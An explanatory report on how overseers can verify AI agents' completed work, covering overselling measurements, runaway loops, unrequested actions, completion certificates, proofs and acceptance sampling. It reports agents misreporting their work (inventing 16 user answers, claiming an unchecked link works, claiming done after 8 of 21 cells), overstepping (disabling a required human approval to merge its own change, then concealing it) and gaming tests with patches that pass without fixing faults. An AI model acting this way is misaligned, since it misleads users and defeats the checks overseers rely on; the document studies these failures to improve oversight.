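They measured "overselling", or giving a user the impression that the work is materially better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence in the session supports. They used Claude Opus 5 as the judge. To write its instructions, they drafted a short description of overselling, had Claude Fable expand it, and edited the result by hand. They tried the instructions on 100 random sessions, compared some verdicts with their own, and made corrections. GPT-5.6 Sol then challenged each verdict of severe overselling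 by writing the best defense of the agent it could, and the researchers used the disagreements to revise the instructions again.

The judge listed the agent's claims and looked for evidence about each one in the session record. A claim counted as overselling if the record contradicted it, or if the agent said it had checked something it hadn't. A caveat excused the agent only if it named the specific gap. For example, "Let me know if you run into problems" wasn't enough, because a user couldn't learn from it that nobody had run the tests. A later correction didn't excuse the agent either.

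The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions. At that rate, a team that runs 50 sessions a week would have about one severe case a week. A case was severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, such as untested code going live or a hidden loss of data. In one flagrant case, an agent had to ask the user 16 design questions, but the tool for asking them was broken and returned blank answers. The agent made up all 16 answers and saved them as the user's decisions. In a milder case, an agent listed a menu link as "verified working" although it couldn't get past the login page to check the link.

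These verdicts can identify many honest mistakes, because an agent with good evidence for its claim wasn't overselling. They are less useful for distinguishing carelessness from lying. The severe cases include careless claims with serious consequences and invented details with no sign of intent, so 1.8% isn't the rate at which agents lie. The clearest evidence of lying is a record in which the agent notes that a test failed and then tells the user it passed. That evidence may not exist if the agent doesn't write down its reasoning.

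The true rate of overselling could be higher or lower than the researchers' figure. They had trouble catching agents that misled users by leaving something out, which would make the figure too low. AI judges can also be wrong. Advani had several of them score conversations one at a time on whether the agent had completed the task. The best judge scored a false claim of success as more doubtful than a true one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Advani's judges were older models with shorter instructions, and they had to recognize failures that might have left no trace in the conversation.

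### Runs that don't end

An agent can also continue for too long. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, distinguish between continuing after the task is complete and repeating earlier steps for no good reason. The repetition can go on forever if the program has no working limit.

Hou, Wang and colleagues (*When Agents Do Not Stop*, 2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops like this and confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects. In one project, the program requests a plan from a model and tries again whenever it can't read the answer. If the model keeps making the same formatting error, the program keeps requesting new plans, and each one costs money. In a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA, when the model returns a blank answer, the program adds a message to the record asking for a real one and tries again. The record grows each time, so each attempt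 costs more than the last.

Most frameworks offer a limit on rounds, but it only guarantees that the program stops if it covers the whole loop. If a program allows an agent 10 rounds per attempt and starts a new attempt whenever a reviewer rejects the work, the total number of rounds has no limit. Hou and colleagues also treat a loop as unlimited if it ends only when the model decides to stop. Their figures cover programs that could run forever and don't measure how often any of them did.

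A fixed limit saves money, but it doesn't help an overseer tell progress from busywork. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent repeatedly revise a piece of work and measured the effect of each version on simulated users whom the agent couldn't observe. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but in 56% of them the result stayed the same or got worse. When the program relied on the agent's verdicts, it accepted every change and ended up 19% below the best version it had reached. This was a small pilot with one agent, so the percentages may not carry over to other work.

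The experiment suggests an easy precaution of keeping the best version so far and measuring each new one by something other than the agent's own judgment. A company whose agent is rewriting a payment reminder could count how many customers pay after each version and stop the agent when the number no longer rises. If the agent has run too long by then, the company has lost some time and money but can still send the best reminder.

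### Doing more than the task required

Agents also do things that nobody asked for, and the measured rates depend heavily on the tasks and on what counts as unrequested. *SNARE* (2026) found such behavior in 19.5% of 10,000 runs, but its tasks were designed to provoke it. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents changed code they had no reason to touch in up to 59% of runs on coding tasks. They also left behind unrequested test scripts or drafts in up to 79% of runs on system tasks, though an extra test script is usually only a nuisance.

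Lim and Neo divide an agent's actions into requested work, side effects that the work makes necessary, extra work, and destructive shortcuts. If an agent has to merge duplicate customer records, putting phone numbers into a standard format may be necessary for finding the duplicates, but deleting customers who haven't bought anything for five years is extra work. Suggesting extra work without doing it counts in the agent's favor. Reporting extra work afterwards, with instructions for undoing it, helps only if the work can be undone. Many small unrequested changes can also add up to a serious overrun.

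Clear boundaries and requests for permission both seem to reduce overstepping. Qu and colleagues found that telling the agent what it may touch worked for Claude Code and cut overstepping by 12 to 17 percentage points for every underlying model they compared. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of security research, notes that in the same tests an agent that asked before continuing overstepped much less than more permissive agents did.

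Some agents go further and remove the checks on their own work. The study that measured overselling found severe cases of this in 1.9% of sessions, although one user's sessions accounted for almost half of them. The agents often reasoned that a change was too small to need the full procedure. In one case, a project required a second person to approve each change before it went live. The agent switched off that requirement, put its own change through, and switched the requirement back on. It told the user only that the automatic tests had passed and that it was merging the change.

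## Making the delegate show that the work is complete

When an agent reports that a table has no duplicates left, it makes a claim about every record. Anyone can refute the claim by pointing to one leftover pair, but confirming it requires checking the whole table. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) draws the same contrast for software. A failing test shows only that one bad case exists, while a proof has to cover all cases, so Keles finds it easier to believe someone who reports a bug than someone who announces a verified program.

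The asymmetry also applies to a list of requirements. If a job has twelve, failing one makes the work incomplete even if the other eleven are met. An overseer who hears only "done" has to work out what the requirements were and look for evidence that each was met. The delegate can save much of that effort by listing the requirements with evidence for each, which also makes the gaps visible.

*StructAgent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that had to fill 21 spreadsheet cells with the host cities of three conferences over seven years. The agent claimed to be done after filling eight. A separate auditing step rechecked the required cells, rejected the claim and accepted the work only when all 21 were full.

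A list also helps an overseer notice what is missing. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes a verifier that compares several attempts at the same task. The verifier uses the task's requirements to decide what to examine, even when every attempt left something out. Comparing the attempts alone would never reveal a section that all of them lack.

But "nothing is left to do" also implies that the list is complete, and evidence about the listed items can't establish that. Someone can refute the claim by naming one missing requirement, such as preserving a customer's refusal of advertising during a merge.

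### Evidence-Carrying Termination

Liu built a stopping rule on this idea in August 2026 and called it Evidence-Carrying Termination. An agent may end its run as complete only after a separate program has checked a structured claim for every required answer. The program follows fixed rules and contains no language model, so the same inputs always produce the same decision.

Suppose a company asks an agent for the total value of September orders from Ohio customers. Before the run, somebody other than the agent writes the requirement list. It specifies which answers the agent must give (here, one total), which places and dates the evidence must cover, how many pieces of evidence each answer needs, and which calculations and how much rounding are allowed.

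While the agent works, a trusted program writes a receipt for each tool call. The receipt identifies the call and shows whether it succeeded and what places and dates it covered. It also contains fingerprints of the data, short codes that change if the data change.

When the agent thinks it has finished, it submits a certificate. For each required answer, the certificate gives the value, the receipts that support it and the calculation that leads from one to the other. In this case it might give $125, cite a receipt showing three orders, and name addition as the calculation. The verifier then asks these questions in order:

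1. Does the certificate belong to this task and this version of the record?
2. Does it include every required answer and no forbidden extras, without duplicate or conflicting entries?
3. Does each cited receipt exist, and did the tool call succeed?
4. Are there enough receipts, and do they cover the right customers and dates?
5. Does the requirement list allow this calculation?
6. Does repeating the calculation give the same answer, within the permitted rounding?

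If any answer is no, the verifier returns "continue" with codes for the reasons. An agent that added up August's orders fails the fourth check and needs a new query. One that wrote $152 instead of $125 fails the sixth and only has to redo the sum. The verifier also returns "continue" if it has an internal error. Because "continue" doesn't prove that the agent can never succeed, a separate rule decides when to declare it stuck.

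Refusing a claim doesn't have to interrupt the work. *Gamma* (2026) applies similar checks to a robot's reports of its own progress. The checking program can put a claim on hold and recheck it as new camera images arrive, while the robot continues its current step.

### What Liu's experiments found

Liu first tested the verifier on 36 tasks with synthetic data. Each task had one sound version and eight with a deliberate fault, such as a missing answer, evidence about the wrong customer or a reference to a receipt that didn't exist. The verifier accepted all 36 sound versions and none of the 288 faulty ones. Liu compared it mainly with a critic taken from existing agent software, which accepted 252 of the faulty versions and wrongly classified the agent as stuck in the other 36.

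This contrast overstates the verifier's advantage, because Liu designed the faults around what the verifier checks. The critic also decided every case by permissive shortcut rules, without consulting a language model. A language model that read the whole record was a stronger baseline, but it still accepted 56 faulty cases and did not accept 18 of the 36 sound ones.

Another comparison rule had the correct answers in advance and still accepted 144 faulty cases, presumably because the answers were right and only the evidence was bad. A manager who only wants the Ohio total might not mind bad evidence behind a right answer, but one who doesn't already know the total can't distinguish that from a wrong answer.

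Liu also removed the checks one at a time. Without the check for missing answers, the verifier accepted all 36 cases that had no answer, and without the repeated calculation, it accepted all 36 cases with an altered figure. Removing the check on failed tool calls made no difference, because other checks caught the same faults.

In the second experiment, agents could keep working after a refusal. The verifier allowed no premature stops, while the existing controller allowed 40. The added strictness didn't reduce the amount of finished work. Agents completed the task with proper support in 97 of 132 runs under the verifier and 92 of 132 under the controller. Besides the extra tokens, the verifier added about 0.9 decision rounds, 2.3 seconds and a quarter of a cent to each run.

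Those totals include the 66 runs that started from a complete state. If all 66 ended with proper support, as the counts suggest, agents under the verifier finished only 31 of the 66 incomplete runs, compared with 26 under the controller. In the other 35, the verifier prevented a false claim of completion, but the agents didn't finish the work.

The certificate shows that each answer has support in the record, but not that the orders table is correct or that the company asked for the right total. The method assumes that the requirement list is adequate and that the program writing the receipts records what actually happened. If the program made up a consistent set of receipts, all the fingerprints would still match. The verifier can repeat only a fixed set of calculations, such as sums, differences and rankings, so it can't recompute the judgment that two customers called J. Kim are the same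 person.

### Logs and repeat runs

Much delegated work can't be reduced to calculations, so overseers need other evidence that it is complete. A log is usually the easiest to get, but the program running the agent has to write it, because a log in the agent's own words only adds to the agent's claims.

A log is more useful when each claim cites a specific place in it. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), a model investigating an agent's work must cite a source for every claim. To check a claim that a user's savings goal is $20,000, a program fetches the stored number and compares the two. If a claim needs interpretation, a separate model checks it using only the claim and the cited passage. In one example, the system rejected a claim that the agent had emailed a report because it couldn't retrieve the cited source. The system keeps both accepted and rejected claims so that an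 auditor can examine them.

The overseer can get stronger evidence that the delegate did what it described by repeating the steps from the same copy of the data and comparing the results. This works well for a script that merges records, but not for steps that affect other people, such as sending 3,000 emails. Matching results are also weak evidence that the steps were sensible, since a script that merges everyone with the same surname will make the same mistakes every time.

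Repeat runs are especially good for refuting claims. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) presents a system that records its checks, the evidence behind them and whatever remains unresolved, so that someone else can replay and challenge its decision. In the paper's case study, a benchmark had rewarded a program that violated the task's written acceptance condition, and the system kept a counterexample that anyone could run.

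### Comparing before and after

Unlike logs and repeat runs, which start from what the delegate did, a comparison of the data before and after the work starts from the result, so it can also reveal changes the delegate never mentioned. *Veritas* (2026), a system that writes checks for agent tasks, gives these comparisons priority over logs and conversations. If the final state is wrong, the agent fails regardless of what it did or said along the way. When the available evidence can't show whether the agent met a requirement, *Veritas* instructs the model writing the checks to skip that requirement rather than invent a test.

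For the customer database, a program can compare Friday's table with the merged one field by field and remove the differences recorded in the merge log. Any remaining difference is an unlogged change. The program can then count the logged changes by type. Suppose it finds that merging replaced 611 phone numbers and switched 38 customers from "no advertising" to "advertising". A manager who didn't think about advertising when writing the instructions would probably notice the second number.

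Software is harder to compare because a program can receive far more inputs than anyone can try. When the company Runtime Verification rewrote a piece of C software in Rust, it fed the same inputs to both versions and compared the outputs. One mismatch led the company to a real defect, where the calculated size of a buffer could exceed what a 32-bit number can hold. After fixing a mismatch in the rewrite, the company found no differences in 54,019 runs. Those runs covered 93% of the measured transitions between blocks of code, so a difference could remain in the other 7%.

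Passing tests is a poor substitute for this comparison. *CHILL-Harness* (2026) classes passing tests as strong evidence of completion and an agent's completion signal as weak evidence. But Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, found that models often write security patches that pass the tests without fixing the underlying fault. They asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious vulnerabilities. A patch counted as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and made no erroneous change to the program's behavior, and few patches did both. Some changed how the application worked, which a test written for the vulnerability may not detect.

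### What a proof leaves open

When a program has practically unlimited inputs, no number of test runs can cover every case, but a mathematical proof can. Tomašev and colleagues therefore list formal code verification among the tasks a principal could delegate without having to trust the delegate.

Until recently, such proofs took experts years. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), its model Claude has now proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and the limits of its guarantee. Anthropic and its partner Theorem started from 239 small test programs that the libraries' developers had already written to feed random data into their code. Software turned each test program into a theorem stating that the program never crashes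 on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. Claude wrote the proof, and a proof checker called Rocq verified it, so nobody has to read the roughly 600,000 lines of a typical proof.

When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the theorem for the patched version. An agent could cheat here by deleting so much of a program that the remaining code can't crash. Anthropic and Theorem discouraged this by penalizing patches, rewarding Claude for proving which inputs a patch affected, and auditing the changes.

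Lim and colleagues use a small example to show how a library can have a bug even when the proof is valid. The library lets other programs open a block of data, read from it in pieces and close it. The developers' test program opens a block, reads from it once and closes it, and this never crashes. If another program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte block, the second read should stop after the remaining 24 bytes, but the library compares the request with the full 64 and reads 16 bytes past the end. The proof is still valid because the theorem covers only what the test program does.

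Lim and colleagues propose proving theorems about test programs that can make any permitted sequence of calls. They have published such programs for 29 libraries as a challenge, since the proofs will be harder. Such a proof would still show only that the library doesn't crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes bugs that break the unstated rules of how software should work, and these rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a shop's website could give every customer somebody else's discount without crashing.

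A proof checker confirms that a statement follows from its definitions and assumptions, but not that it is the statement someone wanted proved. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example in which an AI system had to translate into formal language the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. The system declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition never holds and the false claim becomes provable. The paper also cites a study in which 89.5% of an agent's translations of graduate-level statements passed the software's checks for valid form, but only 60.5% expressed the intended meaning.

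The statement is easier to check when mathematicians already agree on it. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, although Anthropic recounts that its first proof ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. A customer database has no standard statement of correctness, so the company has to read the proposed one and decide whether it covers what the company cares about.

Mistakes can also occur in the parts that a proof doesn't cover. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports that over a decade of projects, bugs kept turning up in the unverified code connecting verified components to everything else, while large verified components stayed free of them. Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead state which properties they proved, what they assumed and what they left unproved. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed a set of proofs called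 sp1-lean in this way, starting with the axioms, statements the checker accepts without proof.

### A completion report for the customer database

The same separation is useful in a report on work that nobody could prove correct. The following report is a response to the page of instructions the company gave its agent.

| Part | What the agent reports | Can the overseer check it cheaply? |
|---|---|---|
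| Done | Merged 2,214 pairs with the same name and email address, leaving 37,786 of 40,000 records. | Yes. A program compares the log with both tables. |
| Kept the same | 118,402 orders worth $9,641,877 before and after. No billing address changed. | Yes, with a few database queries. |
| Changed by merging | The newer entry replaced 611 phone numbers and 38 refusals of advertising. | Yes for the counts. A person must decide whether the changes are acceptable. |
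| Not done | 96 pairs share a name and email address but have two billing addresses. List attached. | Yes. A search for duplicates should return exactly these pairs. |
| Not checked | Whether any merged pair belongs to two people; whether anyone has records under different email addresses; changes to the live table since Friday evening. | Only the changes to the live table. The other two may require calls to customers. |
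| Assumptions | "Newer" means edited last, not created last. The choice matters in 31 merges, marked in the log. | Partly. The 31 merges are easy to find, but assumptions the agent didn't notice are not. |
| How to reproduce | Run the attached script on Friday's copy. It takes 11 minutes and should produce an identical table. | Yes. |
| Time and cost | 3 hours 10 minutes; $41. | Yes, from the company's own bills. |

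The data manager can check most of this report in under an hour. The manager should write the queries independently, because the agent's script may repeat the agent's mistakes. If the company cares about the 38 refusals, it can restore them from the log before anyone sends an advertisement. The report also mentions the live table, which gives the manager a reason to look at the weekend's changes before replacing that table.

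The company required that no two records share a name and email address, but it also told the agent to leave pairs with two billing addresses alone. These instructions conflict for the 96 remaining pairs, so the company now has to decide what to do with them. The agent also slightly overstepped by making 31 doubtful merges, because it had been told to leave small groups of unclear cases alone. The manager may want to reverse those merges.

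If a long "not checked" list makes an agent's work look worse, the agent has a reason to keep the list short. The company can limit this by requiring the report to mark every item in its instructions as done, not done or not checked. A missing item is then easy to spot, unless the company left it out of the instructions too.

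## Designing the acceptance test

The agent's completion report did not show whether any of the 2,214 merges had combined the records of two different people. No database query can determine this, so the company needs an acceptance test, a procedure for deciding whether finished work meets the agreed criteria. The test's designer has to find something to compare the work with, then decide how much to inspect, how many errors to tolerate and what to do if the work fails.

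### Where the right answer comes from

Software testers use the word "oracle" for any means of telling a right result from a wrong one. Good oracles are often missing, and *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes this as a bottleneck for automated testing. If an agent is merging duplicate customer records, a written specification may provide an oracle, such as the rule that no two records share a name and an email address. Testers can also derive one from something they already trust. For example, the total value of all orders should be the same before and after the merge, and shuffling the rows beforehand shouldn't change which pairs the agent merges. A crash is a failure in almost any program. When none of this is enough, a person has to judge, perhaps by phoning two customers called J. Kim to find out whether they are the same person.

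People may also disagree about the right answer. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) points out that one engineer's oracle may differ from another's, or from a user's. The sales team might want a married couple's two accounts merged, while the billing department wants them separate. The company has to settle this before counting errors.

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal, 2026) notes that language models now both write oracles and serve as oracles. A model that reads the finished program may write a test that confirms whatever the program does, and *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites experiments in which models tended to do this. If the agent's script keeps the newer advertising setting, a test written from the script will check for that setting. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma (2026)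 had models write oracles from business requirements without seeing the code, and the oracles matched the requirements more closely than the software. Writing the test from the instructions is therefore better, although the test will repeat any mistake in them.

The acceptance test also needs testing. In *VerifierBench* (2026), models wrote programs to check the work of AI agents. Programs that rejected everything caused 88% to 96% of each model's false rejections. A company can catch such a program by running it on one known good result. It should also run its checker on one known bad result, in case the checker accepts everything.

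### How much a sample proves

Checking all 2,214 merges by hand would take days, so the data manager inspects a random sample. NIST's *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?*, from the US standards agency's statistics handbook, defines such a plan by two numbers. The manager inspects n items and refuses the work if more than c are defective. If a share p of all the merges is wrong, and the sample is a small part of the whole, the chance of accepting the work is

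P(accept) = Σₖ₌₀ᶜ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose the manager inspects 100 merges and accepts the work with at most one error. The formula becomes (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ + 100p(1 − p)⁹⁹. When 1% of the merges are wrong, this is 0.366 + 0.370, or about 74%. When 5% are wrong, it is about 4%.

| Merges that are wrong | Accepted: 100 checks, at most 1 error | Accepted: 132 checks, at most 3 errors | Accepted: 200 checks, at most 1 error |
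|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 91% | over 99% | 74% |
| 1% | 74% | 96% | 40% |
| 2% | 40% | 73% | 9% |
| 5% | 4% | 10% | 0.04% |

Statisticians call the chance of refusing good work the producer's risk and the chance of accepting bad work the consumer's risk. Both depend on which error rates count as good and bad. If the company considers 1% good and 5% bad, the plan with 100 checks has a producer's risk of 26% and a consumer's risk of 4%. That is hard on the delegate, who would have about one in four good jobs refused.

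NIST describes how to control both risks by fixing two points on the curve of acceptance chances and solving for the number of checks, n, and the number of permitted errors, c. Suppose the company wants to refuse work with a 1% error rate no more than 5% of the time and accept work with a 5% error rate no more than 10% of the time. The smallest plan that does both has 132 checks and permits three errors. Adding 32 checks and permitting more errors cuts the producer's risk from 26% to 4% but raises the consumer's risk to 10%.

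The company's page of instructions called for 200 checks with at most one error. This test is much stricter than the 0.5% error rate it seems to allow. The manager would refuse a table with exactly that error rate about a quarter of the time, and a table with a 1% error rate 60% of the time.

A sample without errors doesn't prove that the rest has none. If the error rate is p, the chance of finding no error in n checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 200 clean checks, the manager can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of the merges are wrong, which still allows about 33 wrong merges among the 2,214. If the manager finds the one error that the plan permits, the upper limit rises to about 2.4%, or roughly 50 wrong merges.

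These figures assume that the manager recognizes every wrong merge. A manager who notices only half of them will see a 5% error rate as 2.5%, and will accept the table under the 100-check plan 28% of the time instead of 4%. A colleague can measure the manager's detection rate by slipping 20 known wrong merges into a practice sample and counting how many the manager catches. A larger sample doesn't help with errors that the manager never recognizes, such as a correct match that erased a customer's refusal of advertising.

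Checking a sample of merges won't uncover duplicates that the agent missed, and the sample will contain few cases from small, risky groups. A random sample of 100 merges would include only one or two of the 31 that the agent marked as resting on an assumption, so the manager should check all 31 separately. The overseer should draw the sample, since a delegate could pick the easy cases.

### Stopping the check early

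If the first eight merges include three wrong ones, the manager doesn't need to inspect another 124 to know that there is a problem with the merging. In a sequential plan, the manager uses the results so far to decide whether to accept the work, refuse it or take another sample, as NIST explains in *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to do this one item at a time while controlling the risks of accepting bad work and refusing good work.

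His method compares two possible error rates, here 1% and 5%. A wrong merge is five times as likely in a 5% table as in a 1% table, and a correct merge is 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, times as likely. The manager starts at 1 and, after each check, multiplies by 5 if the merge is wrong or by 0.95/0.99 if it is correct. Let α be the permitted producer's risk and β the permitted consumer's risk. The manager refuses the work when the product reaches (1 − β)/α, accepts it when the product falls to β/(1 − α), and otherwise keeps checking.

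With α = 5% and β = 10%, the limits are 18 and 0.105. The manager accepts the work after 55 checks if there are no errors, or after 95 if there is one, and rejects it if there are two errors in the first nine checks. By Wald's approximations, the test takes about 81 checks on average for a table with 1% errors and 58 for one with 5%, compared with 132 for the fixed plan with similar risks. A single run can take much longer, so the company should set a maximum and decide in advance what happens when the manager reaches it.

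The manager also has to fix the limits before starting, because stopping whenever the tally looks good is a much worse rule. For example, if 5% of a table's entries are wrong, the first 20 checks will find no errors 36% of the time.

If the testing budget runs out before there is enough evidence to pass or fail the work, the right verdict may be "inconclusive". *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, includes this verdict. Suppose an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time. If it succeeds in 45 of 50 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive. If it succeeds in 180 of 200, the range narrows to between 85.3% and 93.5%, so the agent passes.

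### Trying again until something passes

A test that rejects most defective work on a single attempt can become unreliable when the delegate may keep trying. Suppose a defective version has a 5% chance of passing and the delegate submits twenty defective versions. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An overseer who sees only the version that passed would think it had passed a strict test.

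An unreliable test can pass on a rerun even though the work hasn't changed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that rerunning checks until they pass, without recording the attempts, lets work that passed by luck build up among the accepted work. A rerun is reasonable after a network failure if the record shows that neither the work nor the test changed.

After a pass, the overseer wants to know how likely the work is to be sound. Let π be the share of submissions that are sound, T the chance that a sound one passes and F the chance that a defective one passes. Sound submissions that pass make up πT of the total, and defective ones that pass make up (1 − π)F. Therefore

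P(sound | pass) = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

Suppose an acceptance test passes 95% of sound submissions and 5% of unsound ones. If 80% of submissions are sound, one that passes has a 99% chance of being sound. If only 10% are sound, that chance drops to 68% with the same test.

Real checkers can be much worse than this. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a checker reviewed 229 retail tasks done by AI agents. It passed 76 of the 92 correct results and 54 of the 137 incorrect ones, so 58% of the results it passed were correct. In a small trial with airline tasks, it passed 10 of 17 correct results and 16 of 41 incorrect ones, so only 38% of the results it passed were correct. The checker passed 39% of incorrect results in both cases. The airline figure was lower because a smaller share of the airline results were correct, and the checker rejected a larger share of those correct results.

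More attempts don't raise this probability. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula. If the agent may try up to N times and the overseer takes a version that passed, the chance of ending up with sound work is

P(sound | pass) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ),

where s = πT + (1 − π)F is the chance that any one attempt passes. For the agent whose attempts are sound 10% of the time, the results are as follows.

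| Attempts allowed | Ends with sound work | Ends with defective work | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 4.5% | 86.0% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 17.0% | 47.0% |
| 20 | 64.5% | 30.6% | 4.9% |
| No limit | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) drew attention to this ceiling at a time when many researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones by trying often enough. They had models write at least 200 programs for each task in a standard benchmark, selected those that passed the benchmark's tests, and used a longer set of hidden tests to check which were correct. Some weak models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries.

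In a second experiment, they scored the first program that passed, adding a point if it was correct and subtracting points if it was wrong. When the penalty for a wrong program was four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even though attempts themselves carried no penalty. When the penalty for a wrong program was high enough, it was best not to try at all. For some other models, false passes built up more slowly and the best limit was higher.

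Stroebl and colleagues also found that later passes were less trustworthy, because the easy tasks had already passed. Suppose half of a company's tasks are easy, and the agent's attempts at them are sound 60% of the time, but it cannot do the other half. With the same test as before, a version that passes on the first attempt is sound 89% of the time. This falls to 28% if the first pass comes on the fifth attempt, and to less than 1% if it comes on the tenth. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked answers that had passed, and the share of false passes rose with the number of attempts needed to pass. AI judges underestimated the problem. The overseer should therefore ask how many attempts came before the pass.

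A stricter pass mark may help, but a short trial won't show how much. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that two checkers can give the same accuracy when the pass mark is low and few attempts are needed, but very different accuracy when the mark is high.

Adding more judges doesn't always make an acceptance test more accurate. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that a third were accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the share of correct answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On difficult science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and nine verdicts improved the final accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points.

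Iyengar also found that stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch. The tests in one programming benchmark passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an old and weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that programs that passed were more likely to be wrong if they came from weaker models, because weaker models write more wrong programs in the first place. For example, if the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and the tests pass every correct program, then 88% of the weak model's passing programs are correct, against 97% of the strong model's.

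Many agents revise the refused version instead of starting again, and a revision can break something that worked. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, propose a rule for when to stop revising. Let b be the probability that the current version is sound, r the chance that a revision repairs a defective version and d the chance that it damages a sound one. Another round changes the probability of sound work by

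(1 − b)r − bd,

which is positive only when b < r/(r + d). In one of their tests, on school mathematics problems with deliberately difficult conditions, the rule ended with 60.6 percentage points more valid results than always revising five times. It used 0.72 rounds on average.

*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) gives real values for these quantities. A checker flagged 540 of a model's 1,319 answers, and the model retried those questions. It corrected 58 of the 473 wrong answers and spoiled 50 of the 67 correct ones, for a net gain of eight. At those rates, retrying a question improves accuracy on average only if the chance that the existing answer is right is below 14%. Among the flagged answers that chance was 12%, so the retries helped only slightly.

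### Estimating what nobody has found

Reviewers can also use the defects they have found to estimate how many remain. Suppose two people independently review the whole merged table. One finds 20 defects, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 20 defects. If that reviewer finds half of all defects, then 15 is half of the total, which must be about 30. In general, the estimate is

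N = n₁n₂/m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the two reviewers' counts and m is the number in common. Together, the reviewers found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different defects, so about five remain unseen. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake.

The numbers here are small, so chance alone makes the estimate rough. Even if every assumption holds, these lists are consistent with anywhere from zero to about eleven unseen defects.

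The main assumption is independence, meaning that the second reviewer is as likely to find a defect the first one found as one the first one missed. This fails when some defects are easier to spot than others. Suppose the ten shared defects were all ones that anyone would have found, such as a merged customer with two dates of birth. They wouldn't help estimate the number of subtle defects. Among the subtle ones, the reviewers found ten and five with none in common, so the formula would put no upper limit on the total.

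Reviewers with the same training, or two copies of the same AI model, tend to miss the same defects, which also makes the estimate too low. The estimate will be too high if the reviewers split up the work. For example, if one mostly checks customers from A to M and the other from N to Z, they will find few defects in common, however thorough they are.

*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts versions of the method by whether they allow some defects to be harder to find and some testers to be more skilled. The two-person formula allows for reviewers of unequal skill but not for defects of unequal difficulty. More reviewers help, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum for a usable estimate at four. Few companies will pay four people to read the same table, so an estimate from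 two is best treated as a warning. If it is high, there is probably more to find, but a low estimate is only weak evidence that the work is clean.

### When another test costs more than it saves

A test is worth paying for only if its result could change what someone does. Suppose 5% of merges are wrong in one in five of the agent's jobs, and 1% are wrong in the rest. A second pass over the data costs $800 and reduces a 5% error rate to 1%. Each check costs $1 of the manager's time. The table below shows each plan's expected cost, including the checks, beyond what the company would pay if it already knew the error rate.

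| Plan | A wrong merge costs $20 | A wrong merge costs $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept without testing | $194 | $3,382 |
| Redo without testing | $640 | $640 |
| 100 checks, at most 1 error | $276 | $395 |
| 132 checks, at most 3 errors | $180 | $496 |
| 200 checks, at most 1 error | $581 | $582 |
| Wald's test | about $127 | about $446 |

When a wrong merge costs $20, even a perfect test could save no more than $194. The company's plan, with 200 checks, costs three times as much as not testing, mostly because it rejects so much good work. When a wrong merge costs $200, the plan with 100 checks is the cheapest of these options. It rejects many good tables, but that matters less when accepting a bad one is so expensive. According to NIST, Harold Dodge, a pioneer of sampling inspection, recommended in 1942 that inspectors vary the amount and severity of inspection with the importance of what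 they inspect.

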